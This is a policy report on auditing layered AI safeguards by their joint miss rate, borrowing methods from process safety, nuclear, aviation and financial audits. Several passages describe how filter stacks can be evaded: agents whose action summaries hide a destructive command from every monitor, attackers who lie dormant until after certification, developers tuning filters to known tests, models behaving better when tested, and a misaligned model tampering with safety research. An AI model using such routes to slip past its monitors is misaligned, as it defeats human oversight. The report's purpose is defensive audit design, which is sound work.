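LOPA depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard can qualify for one scenario but not another, and that mistakes are common. The conference paper *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* adds that analysts usually confirm effectiveness and independence during the analysis, but often nobody considers how to audit a layer until someone has to.

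### Points for separation and diversity

LOPA gives a layer full credit or none. Within a single safety system, engineers give redundant parts partial credit using IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its process-industry counterpart.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) provides a way to set β, the share of failures that have a common cause in the beta-factor model. Engineers score the system on a checklist of factors such as separation, diversity, staff training and protection from heat or damp, then convert the total into a value of β. For a pair of redundant components, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the decision-making electronics and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. A lower score means a higher β and therefore less credit for redundancy.

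The difference can decide whether a design is acceptable. Suppose two redundant sensors each fail to respond 1% of the time. If they failed independently, both would fail together 0.01% of the time. With β at 10%, both would fail about 0.11% of the time, and with β at 1%, about 0.02%. The third of the standard's four safety integrity levels requires a figure below 0.1%, so only the sensors with the lower β could meet it. A full calculation also allows for faults that routine tests don't find. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, covers both these faults and common causes.

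IEC 61511 sets a firmer limit on protection layers in a plant's ordinary control system. If a fault in that system starts a hazardous event, the system can normally provide no more than one layer, and that layer can reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most.

The β checklists are also a form of counting. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* reproduces a related checklist with two scoring columns, one of which gives a pair of channels up to 100 points for diversity if one is electronic and the other mechanical, and up to 70 if one uses a processor and the other hard-wired electronics. The weights come largely from engineering judgment, and an engineer who is a few points short has a reason to answer generously. SINTEF's *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* covers the IEC method and the older Humphreys' method, which also relies on scores.

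Still, a β checklist is much better than a list of policies. Its items all concern ways components could fail together, and β never reaches zero, so a designer can't get full credit for independence. The bigger limitation for AI is that the IEC method covers hardware-related failures. Two copies of a program contain the same errors even when they run on computers far apart, and IEC 61508 deals with software mainly through rules on how developers write and test it.

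### Reactors that must survive a shared failure

US nuclear rules require a reactor's safety systems to keep working after any single failure. The federal definition of a single failure, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes multiple failures caused by one occurrence. If four emergency pumps share one power supply, losing that supply stops all four but counts as one failure, so the design doesn't pass. Designers therefore have to trace what the pumps depend on.

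The single-failure criterion mainly covers random faults and their knock-on effects. Other rules deal with design errors that redundant equipment may share. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to keep the protection system from failing. Criterion 26 requires two independent systems, built on different design principles, for controlling the nuclear reaction. One of them must use control rods.

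Digital control systems made shared design errors a larger concern, because redundant channels often run identical software. Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follow the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which accepts several kinds of evidence. For a system important to safety, an applicant can try to rule out a common-cause failure in two main ways:

- **Diversity**: each part can perform the safety function alone, and the parts share no power supply, memory or maintenance tool whose failure could disable them all.
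- **Testing**: the applicant tests every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program, on a system that accurately represents the one it will install.

Few systems are simple enough for the second option. An applicant that can't rule out the failure may assume it happens and show that the plant stays within its safety limits. For events expected during the plant's life, one limit is 10% of the guideline radiation dose.

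The applicant may also rely on a backup that the same cause is unlikely to disable. The backup can be a human operator, but only if an evaluation shows that the operator can act reliably and in time. The operator's displays and controls must be diverse too. For example, a manual switch should connect to the safety equipment downstream of the computer that might have failed. Many AI compliance files, by contrast, count a human reviewer as a safeguard without showing what the reviewer would see if the software were wrong.

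### The move to risk-informed alternatives

A 1993 policy required a nuclear plant to have a diverse backup if a shared digital failure could disable a safety function. In *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Veil (2023) told NRC staff about a more flexible policy. An applicant may now show that the failure would add little risk, or that measures other than diversity deal with it adequately. An applicant that can show neither must still provide the diverse backup.

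NRC staff did not base this change on estimates of how often digital systems fail together. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the commissioners that there was too little experience to quantify that probability with confidence. Applicants can instead assume that the shared failure is certain and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The added risk counts as small if it is below one in a million per year for core damage and one in ten million per year for a large early release of radiation. It can be that low if the safety system is rarely needed or other equipment would do its job. Applicants may assume a probability below 1, but it must be cautious and technically justified.

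The NRC also warns against justifying a design solely by a diversity score. In its guidance, it mentions a published method for calculating how diverse a system is, but cautions that nobody has benchmarked the method.

The NRC may loosen its rules further. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in their licence applications instead of requesting separate exemptions. Applicants could also propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

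Another part of the proposal would let plant operators use risk calculations to show that a change doesn't need prior approval. The NRC asks in its slides whether this would work for plants with digital systems. The question is reasonable because a calculation that leaves out shared software errors could make a risky change look harmless.

### Three searches for shared causes in aircraft

Airliner designers have to show that no single failure could destroy the aircraft, and that any combination of failures that could is extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than once in a billion flight hours. If one system fails on one flight in 10,000 and its backup fails on one in 100,000, multiplying the two rates gives one flight in a billion, but this is valid only if the two fail independently.

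ARP4761, a guideline from the engineering body SAE International, describes how to check this through common-cause analysis, which has three parts:

- **Zonal analysis** covers each area of the aircraft, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours, such as a pipe that might leak onto two computers.
- **Particular risks analysis** starts from an event such as a bird strike, a fire or a burst tyre, and traces everything it could damage.
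- **Common mode analysis** looks for a shared design error, component, manufacturing fault or maintenance mistake among parts that the safety calculation treats as independent.

Counting redundant systems does not show whether one failure can disable them all. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. An inventory would have listed the three systems without revealing this risk. Engineers could have looked for it by checking what lay in the path of parts thrown from the engine.

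The evidence includes drawings, inspections of the aircraft and a record of why each claim of independence holds. If the designers can't support a claim, they have to separate the parts, make them different or treat their joint loss as one failure. The design doesn't comply if that one failure could destroy the aircraft. If the designers do show independence, a companion guideline, ARP4754, can allow less stringent development checks on some of the parts.

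### Financial audits start from what could go wrong

US auditors of public companies follow *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they assess a company's controls over its financial reporting. The auditor starts with the financial statements, asks where a significant misstatement could arise, and then selects controls that address that risk.

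Suppose a company wants to prevent staff from recording false sales. Two managers approve each sale using the same spreadsheet, and software matches each sale to a delivery record. If the matching is sufficient on its own, the auditor can test it and ignore the approvals, because the PCAOB does not require tests of redundant controls unless redundancy is a control objective.

The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they provide. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching it operate, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. An auditor who applied this ranking to an AI filter would give little weight to a manager's description of it and much more to running cases through it again.

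Auditors must also consider how weaknesses combine. If the matching software sometimes skips sales and the year-end review is often late, each problem might be minor alone, but together they could let a large false sale through. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material misstatement, the company has a material weakness, and the auditor can't conclude that its controls are effective, even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

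Under AS 2201, if a company argues that another control compensates for the weak one, the auditor has to judge whether that control is precise enough to catch a material error. In judging the weakness, the auditor considers, among other factors, whether the controls are interdependent or redundant. But the standard doesn't require the auditor to express the chance of failure as a percentage, so it is a better model for starting from harm than for measuring independence.

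### Which methods suit AI?

The shared-sensor test is the easiest to apply to AI systems. Suppose an AI agent writes a summary of each action it plans, and two filters and a human reviewer all judge the action from that summary. If the summary leaves out that a command will delete a database, all three may approve the action. Because they rely on the same summary, as the two alarms rely on the same sensor, a LOPA analyst would give them no more than one credit between them. The analyst could give a separate credit to a filter that checks the command itself against a list of patterns. An auditor could find the shared source in a system diagram before running any tests.

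Passing that test does not prove independence. Two filters can run on separate models and still miss the same hard cases, as the experiments on separately written programs suggest. The β values for hardware would also be far too optimistic for AI filters. The IEC checklist gives a pair of sensors a β of at most 10%, while the overlap between the Haiku and Opus filters, on Yang's lenient count, corresponds to a β of about 46%. An engineer who used the 10% figure would have predicted a joint miss rate of about 1.9%, but the actual rate was 5.2%.

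AI evaluators need such estimates less, because they can often measure shared failures directly. They can run thousands of harmful cases through AI filters in a few hours, while a nuclear operator can't wait for enough digital systems to fail together.

The most useful nuclear method may be to assume that a shared failure happens, because this requires no probability estimate. A company could assume that every language-model filter approves its AI agent's command to delete the customer database, then work out what would follow. If the agent has no permission to delete the database, nothing happens. If there is a recent backup that the agent can't reach, the company might lose an hour of work. If there is neither, the company knows that it depends entirely on its filters. This method works less well for harms that nobody can contain afterwards, such as a chatbot giving a user instructions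 for making a weapon.

### Learned, changing and under attack

The older methods also rely on conditions that AI safeguards often don't meet.

| Method | What it relies on | Problem with AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA | Fairly stable failure rates | Miss rates vary with the test cases and the model version |
| β checklists | Shared causes that engineers can see in a design | Models can learn the same mistakes without sharing a component |
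| Exhaustive testing | A limited set of inputs | The possible inputs are practically endless |
| Aviation common-cause analysis | A fixed design and known hazards | Models change, and attackers invent new methods |
| AS 2201 | Agreed accounting rules | People may disagree about which outputs are harmful |

A language model can't be tested in the way the NRC accepts for simple devices, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Testers can only take samples, and the result depends on which cases they choose. The failure rate of Yang's pattern list, for example, differed so much between familiar and unfamiliar fields that a plant engineer would struggle to use an alarm that varied as much.

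AI safeguards can also change without their owner's knowledge. The NRC expects the tested system to represent the installed one accurately, but a provider can switch an AI service to a different model version without the customer asking, as happened during Yang's study. AS 2201 partly addresses this problem by requiring an auditor who tests a control before the end of the year to consider what has changed since, and whether the earlier evidence is still enough. For an AI filter, a new model version would be an obvious reason to repeat the test.

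Under AS 2201, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. Unpredictable testing matters even more for learned safeguards, because a developer can tune a filter to known test cases and improve its score without making it much better at catching other cases.

Attackers are the hardest problem because they can keep trying. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a controller fails by accident and the alarm has one chance to catch the problem. If each variant of a harmful request independently has a 1% chance of getting past an AI system's stack of filters, someone who tries 100 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

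Process safety engineers now face attackers too. In 2017, attackers planted malware known as TRISIS in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper from the industrial automation company Capula, argues that plants can no longer assume their control and safety systems will fail independently, because an attacker could cause both to fail.

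## How could an audit requirement measure risk reduction?

An audit requirement could set a limit on how much of a particular harm can get past all the safeguards combined, and make the organisation test its system against that limit. This works for harms common enough to sample. For rare catastrophes, testing would take too many cases to be practical, so the organisation also has to explain, with evidence, why the remaining risk is low.

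### From a harm to a pass mark

The organisation first names a specific harm scenario, because safeguards that work well against one harm may be useless against another. For example, "the agent deletes a customer's records without permission" is specific enough for testers to write cases and agree on which ones count as harmful, while "misuse of the agent" is too vague to test.

It then decides how often it could tolerate that harm:

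maximum joint miss rate = harmful outcomes tolerated per year / harmful actions expected per year

Suppose a company finds from its logs that its agent proposes about 50 wrongful deletions a year. The company can restore the records from a backup, so it accepts two a year. Its maximum joint miss rate is therefore 2/50, or 4%. It has to set this limit before testing, or it could look at the results and choose a limit it has already met.

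Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that regulators, users and developers must decide how much residual risk to tolerate. In established safety engineering, a named "risk owner" then accepts the risk or pays for more protection. British safety regulators also expect companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI requirement would need a similar rule, because otherwise a company that had reduced the rate to 4% would have no reason to make a cheap change that would reduce it to 1%.

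### Which safeguards count, and what do they share?

Next, the organisation lists only the safeguards that could stop this harm. A filter for offensive language doesn't count as a safeguard against wrongful deletions, just as a plant engineer doesn't count an alarm as protection against an event it can't detect.

The organisation also records what the safeguards share. The table shows this record for two firms like those in the report's opening example. Firm A has five language-model filters, and Firm B has one language-model filter and a pattern list.

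| Possible shared cause | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Three filters use one model and two use another | Only the filter uses a model |
| Vendor | One company hosts all five filters | A vendor hosts the filter, and the firm runs the list |
| Training data | Unknown, but probably overlapping | Unknown for the filter, none for the list |
| Input | All five read the agent's summary of its action | The filter reads the summary, and the list reads the command |
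| Operator | One team | One team |
| Update process | All five update on the same night | The vendor updates the filter, and staff update the list |

An auditor can use the table to decide what to test. Misleading summaries could get past all five of Firm A's filters, so the test should include some. The table also covers failures that ordinary test cases would miss. In both firms, for example, one team could switch off every safeguard by mistake, and a test run with all the safeguards on wouldn't reveal that.

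Auditors can check for this by making a shared part fail on purpose. They could cut Firm A's connection to its vendor and see whether the agent stops or carries on unchecked. If it carries on, seven hours of outages a month would leave it unprotected about 1% of the time, however well the filters score.

### Running everything on the same cases

Testers then run all the safeguards on the same held-out cases, which nobody used to build or tune the safeguards. Many systems stop at the first filter that blocks an action, so later filters never receive it. During the test, each safeguard should record its verdict and pass the case on, so that testers can count the cases that every safeguard missed. Testers also need to run the complete system as customers use it, because one safeguard may change the input to the next.

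These results for the two firms are illustrative:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 5 | 2 |
| Joint misses in 1,000 harmful cases | 40 | 20 |
| Joint miss rate | 4% | 2% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 2.9% to 5.4% | About 1.2% to 3.1% |
| False alarms in 1,000 harmless cases | 90 | 60 |
| Within the 4% limit? | Not shown | Yes |

Firm A has more safeguards, but Firm B performed better on the test. The confidence intervals for their miss rates overlap slightly, but if the true rates were equal, a difference this large would appear only about 1% of the time.

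Firm A's measured rate is exactly 4%, so it would pass if only that figure counted. But its true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, which would mean nearly three wrongful deletions a year instead of two. Requiring the upper end of the interval to meet the limit puts the burden of uncertainty on the firm and gives it a reason to test more cases, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

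Firm B also blocks fewer harmless actions, so it has not bought its lower miss rate with extra false alarms.

### What does each safeguard add?

Since the testers have every safeguard's result on every case, they can calculate how many misses there would be without any one safeguard. Suppose Firm A's five filters together miss 40 actions, and removing each filter in turn would bring the total to 40, 40, 41, 42 and 45. On these cases, two filters catch nothing that the others miss, and the most useful one catches only five actions that the others miss. Firm B's misses would rise from 20 to 100 without its pattern list, and to 180 without its language-model filter.

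Removal tests give a firm a reason to improve the whole set of safeguards, not just individual scores. But they can mislead when two safeguards catch the same actions. Suppose Firm A's two apparently useless filters catch the same ten actions, and no other filter catches them. Removing either filter alone changes nothing, but removing both lets ten more actions through. Testers should therefore also remove safeguards in groups, starting with those that share a model or an input.

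### When nobody has tested the safeguards together

Sometimes a joint test isn't possible, for instance because a vendor won't allow it. The auditor then needs a default assumption about how many failures have a common cause. If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases, the beta-factor model from earlier gives these results:

| Assumed common-cause share (β) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0%, full independence | 1% |
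| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.25% |
| 100%, only one safeguard counts | 10% |

The default should be worse than most firms would measure, so that they have a reason to test. Yang's results showed that the 10% engineers may assume for factory sensors is too generous for language-model filters. A simple rule would credit only the best safeguard until the firm has tested its safeguards together. A regulator might allow 50% for safeguards that work in clearly different ways, such as a filter and a permission limit, but nobody has enough data to say whether that is cautious.

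### A model clause

These steps fit into a clause of about 100 words:

> For each serious harm scenario, the provider shall set a maximum joint miss rate before testing and list the safeguards it relies on and everything those safeguards share. It shall test the safeguards together on representative cases that its developers have not seen. It shall report the joint miss rate, the false alarms and the effect of removing each safeguard. The 95% upper confidence limit of the joint miss rate shall not exceed the maximum. If a safeguard refers a case to a person, that person's decision determines how the case is counted. If safeguards are not tested together, the provider may claim credit only for the most effective one. The provider shall repeat the test after any material change to the model or a safeguard.

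A clause that requires only presence evidence might read:

> The provider shall implement appropriate safeguards against harmful actions, document them, assign an owner to each and review them every year.

Both firms could meet the second clause, and Firm A's file would look more impressive. Only Firm B would meet the first.

The duty to retest needs some flexibility, because a firm that updates its filters every day can't bring in human reviewers for a full test each time. It could rerun the automated part after every update and repeat the whole test at fixed intervals or after a larger change, such as a new base model. It would also have to log which model answered each call, to catch unannounced changes.

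### What if the test cases differ from real use?

A joint miss rate applies only to the cases in the test. Suppose half of the test cases are database commands and half are cloud commands, and the safeguards miss 1% of the database commands and 5% of the cloud commands. The overall miss rate is 3%, within the 4% limit. But if cloud commands make up 80% of the harmful actions in real use, the miss rate in real use would be 4.2%, which is over the limit.

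Testers can correct for this by weighting each case by its share in real use divided by its share in the test. Here, each cloud command would count 1.6 times and each database command 0.4 times. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting. It works only if testers know how the mix of cases in real use differs from the mix in the test. For a new product, they may have to guess, so the provider should also report the miss rate for each type of case. Customers could then apply weights that suit their own use.

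A harder problem is that some failures belong to no scenario on the list. Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure. In a simplified version of their method, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that this chance is below 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is actually 10%, the stake stays level on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore stop testing when the stake reaches $20, with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

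This guarantee holds even if the developer checks the results after every session. An ordinary confidence interval isn't valid under repeated checks, because a developer who stops at the first good result will sometimes pass by luck. An auditor should therefore require either a number of cases fixed in advance or a method designed for repeated checks.

Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 real coding-agent sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. They counted any concrete failure, not just dangerous ones, so we can't infer from this figure how many sessions a search for serious harms would take. But it suggests that a list of scenarios can remain incomplete even after thousands of sessions.

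Someone also has to decide which test actions are harmful. A language model can label them at low cost, but it may miss the same dangerous commands as the filters. The results would then leave out those joint misses. Li and colleagues correct for this by checking some of the model's labels against trusted ones. In their experiment, this reduced the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

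### What if developers train to the test?

Testers can make it harder for developers to tune safeguards to the test cases by keeping the cases secret and replacing some of them each time. They can also detect tuning by comparing the results on old and new cases. If the joint miss rate is 1% on the old cases and 6% on equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably tuned the safeguards to the old ones.

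Test cases can also accidentally reveal the answer. Yang's cases came with short descriptions written by people, which often named the threat. On the lenient count, a DeepSeek filter missed five of 87 harmful actions from unfamiliar fields without the descriptions and none with them. A real agent's commands don't come with such descriptions, so Yang hid them from the language-model filters in the main tests.

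### Does a referral to a person count as a catch?

Some filters can refer an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions depended on whether a referral counted as a catch. Each time, counting it as a catch favoured the filter that made the most referrals. For example, that filter seemed to catch 21 actions that three others missed, but eight of those were only referrals.

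Under the model clause, the human reviewer's decision determines whether a referred case counts as a catch or a miss. If 50 of Firm B's 980 catches were referrals and its reviewers wrongly approved ten of them, the firm would have 30 misses instead of 20. Its joint miss rate would be 3%, with an interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%. Firm B would no longer meet the 4% limit, because the upper end of the interval exceeds it.

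Reviewers should work under normal conditions during the test, because someone who knows that most of the day's cases are harmful will be more suspicious than someone who sees one harmful case among hundreds. Testers can plant harmful cases in the reviewers' ordinary work and block the harmful actions from running if a reviewer approves them. If a firm can't include its reviewers in the test, it should count every referral to them as a miss.

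### What if attackers adapt?

Because attackers can keep trying, it can be more useful to measure how much effort an attack takes than how often a single attempt succeeds. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could do this:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to evade the safeguards, tries to get the AI to fulfil them.
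3. The developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled after a given number of hours.
4. A statistical model compares that effort with the time that real amateurs would be willing to spend, and estimates how much harm would result.

The red team faces nearly all the safeguards at once, so its results are evidence of how well they work together. Account bans are an exception, because banning the testers would slow the work down. Instead, the developer tells the testers when the system would have banned them and adds the time a second team needed to get around a ban. The final estimate also depends on expert guesses about how determined amateurs are, which are much harder to check than the red team's hours.

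An attacker can also wait until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, compares this to the devices that made some cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. If an attacker does nothing until the system is certified, the test results look exactly like those of a system that nobody has attacked. A stricter test can't tell the two apart. Singh shows that the expected number of extra failures is at least:

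later tasks × (failure rate under attack − normal failure rate) × chance that an unattacked system passes

Suppose a certified agent performs 1,000 tasks without further checks. An attack raises its failure rate from 1% to 50%, and unattacked systems pass the test 95% of the time. The attack then causes about 465 extra failures on average.

Singh compared how 48 agents that had passed a test behaved in a simulated bank with and without an attack. Attacked agents broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks, while agents that weren't attacked broke none in the 191 tasks they completed. In another experiment, a monitor shut down any agent that committed too many violations, which cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks. But the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked agents, and they performed only about half their tasks, which explains some of the reduction.

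A joint test therefore needs monitoring after release and a way to withdraw approval. Retesting after every known change isn't enough, because a waiting attacker can strike without any visible change to the model or its safeguards. Monitoring helps only if the first few failures are tolerable.

### How rare a harm can a test rule out?

Even if the safeguards together miss none of n cases, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true joint miss rate is below about 3/n. At a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no misses is (1−r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n.

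| Joint miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 4% | About 75 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A single miss would raise the number of cases needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A firm whose true rate is just below its limit also needs a much larger sample, because halving the gap between the two roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

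For a harm such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, even 3,000 test cases would not be enough to show that a safeguard is adequate. One success could kill thousands of people, so a miss rate of 0.1% might still be far too high. There is also no large record of real attempts to sample from, and testing 3,000 variations on one expert's idea reveals little about approaches the expert never considered. Developers have to combine tests with other reasons to think the harm is unlikely, such as evidence that the model lacks essential knowledge.

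### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. It has three basic parts, which might look like this for the deletion scenario:

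- **Claim**: the agent cannot permanently destroy customer records.
- **Argument**: even if every filter fails, the agent has no access to the backup, and staff can restore the records from it.
- **Evidence**: a test of the agent's permissions and a timed restoration of the records.

The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it can expose an assumption that safeguards are independent. If the company argues that a dangerous command must get past two filters, a reviewer can ask why both wouldn't miss it. The joint test then serves as evidence for that part of the case.

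Clymer and colleagues show how this could work for AI. They break down their main claim, that the assistant does not increase a certain kind of risk above a set threshold, into smaller claims. These include that the test requests are representative, that the red team is at least as capable as real amateurs, and that the model doesn't behave better just because it is being tested. If any of these is false, the main claim may not hold, so an auditor knows what to check. The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to fix a growing risk within a set time, such as a month.

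The 2026 paper *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases into types. The types of evidence include behavioural tests, data from real use and explanations of how a model works internally. This variety is useful for rare harms, because an explanation of why a model can't do something may still hold when a sample is too small to reveal them.

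Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. A developer's safety case should therefore also cover choices such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

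The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept this as a credible objection. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

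The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". But Hawkins quotes the report's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod safety case missed the main dangers, so the accident is strong evidence against careless safety cases but weaker evidence against the method itself.

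Hawkins proposes that developers look for reasons to doubt each claim before they build on it. Some challenges contradict the claim directly, such as a log showing that the agent once changed the backup. Others undermine the link between the evidence and the claim, such as evidence that the permissions test used a different account from the agent's. An independent reviewer then examines the whole case.

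The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but a company with a launch date may not follow it. An auditor could reduce the problem by having a separate team write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. It could also require a joint test wherever sampling is possible, because a developer would find it harder to argue away 40 misses in 1,000 cases than to reword a claim.

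Auditors should also be wary of a single figure for how convincing a safety case is. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such a figure would give trustworthy results in practice. A figure of 97% confidence might look like a measured miss rate but be based mostly on opinion.

### Which existing texts could carry the clause?

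The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would need the least change to measure risk reduction. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, Measure 2.2 requires providers to develop risk scenarios, and Appendix 3.3 requires them to assess how well their safety mitigations work, including against attackers. The Code's glossary mentions large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and rerunning evaluations with stronger or weaker mitigations, which is close to a removal test. Under Measure 7.6, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification must reassess the risks before releasing the change.

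The main gap is that a provider can do all this for one mitigation at a time. Adding "individually and in combination" to Appendix 3.3 would close much of that gap, and Measure 7.3 could require the model report to include the combined result.

Other texts would need slightly larger additions:

| Text | Where the clause could go | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission guidelines on Article 9, or the planned standard EN 18228 | A joint test whenever acceptable residual risk depends on several safeguards |
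| ISO/IEC 42001 | A customer's contract, or the organisation's own objectives | A maximum joint miss rate for each serious scenario |
| NIST AI RMF | Guidance on Measure 2.6 | A joint test, with removal results |
| NIST's AI overlays | The item on quality metrics | A joint miss rate for the model with its safeguards |
| OCC examiners' framework | The "Assurance" heading | A request for the latest joint result and its confidence interval |

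The wording of the requirement would have to vary. The Code covers some harms for which a miss rate is hard to define, such as people losing control of a model, so providers would need to combine joint tests with a safety case. A hiring tool or a bank's fraud filters produce many more cases, so the requirement could rely mainly on a numerical limit there. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, and such a review would be a good time to add the missing wording.

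## Could auditors apply such a requirement to AI?

Methods exist for testing AI safeguards together, but an auditor can use them only if the developer provides the complete system and can't suppress a bad result. So far, outside reviewers of the most advanced models have mostly judged developers' arguments about risk. A larger trial of AI audits is about to start in the United States.

### The White House Accord

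On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Congress could still legislate later.

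The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to these deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Create its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
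| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also have little to audit against at first, because the minimum standards are due a month after the auditors are. Those standards are internal, so two companies could set very different ones.

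Neither the four layers nor the deadlines cover how the controls perform together. The closest they come is having auditors assess whether the controls work, which a company could satisfy with a separate test result for each filter. But the company could also include a maximum joint miss rate in its January standards, which would give its auditor a specific limit to test.

Executives at audit firms have criticised the accord for a different omission. The head of the assessment firm Schellman objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary tagged with the name of the audit firm A-LIGN,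 adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms have a commercial interest here. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry rules would keep out some of its competitors. The criticism is still fair, since a developer that can choose any auditor has little reason to choose a demanding one. But most proposed remedies concern organisational independence, and Desai's warning about scope is more useful for finding shared failures. If an auditor's contract only covers testing three filters separately, a customer may mistake three good results for an assessment of the whole system.

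### Auditing a claim about risk

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has already done a review that was closer to an audit of risk than of controls. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If it had access to a company's systems, it might, for example, tamper with safety research.

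Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. Some are about the models, such as that they are unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. Others are about mitigation, such as that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations. An appendix describes the safeguards, which include automated monitoring, code reviews, closed test environments and classifiers that block actions.

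An auditor with a list of controls could have ticked off each of these safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, instead asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

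How long a safety finding stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, a more capable successor could be dangerous even with the same safeguards. An annual audit would suit such a finding poorly. A better rule would make the finding expire when the model passes a stated level of capability, and then require new evidence about the safeguards.

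METR read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor limited to published documents would have rated the safeguards too highly.

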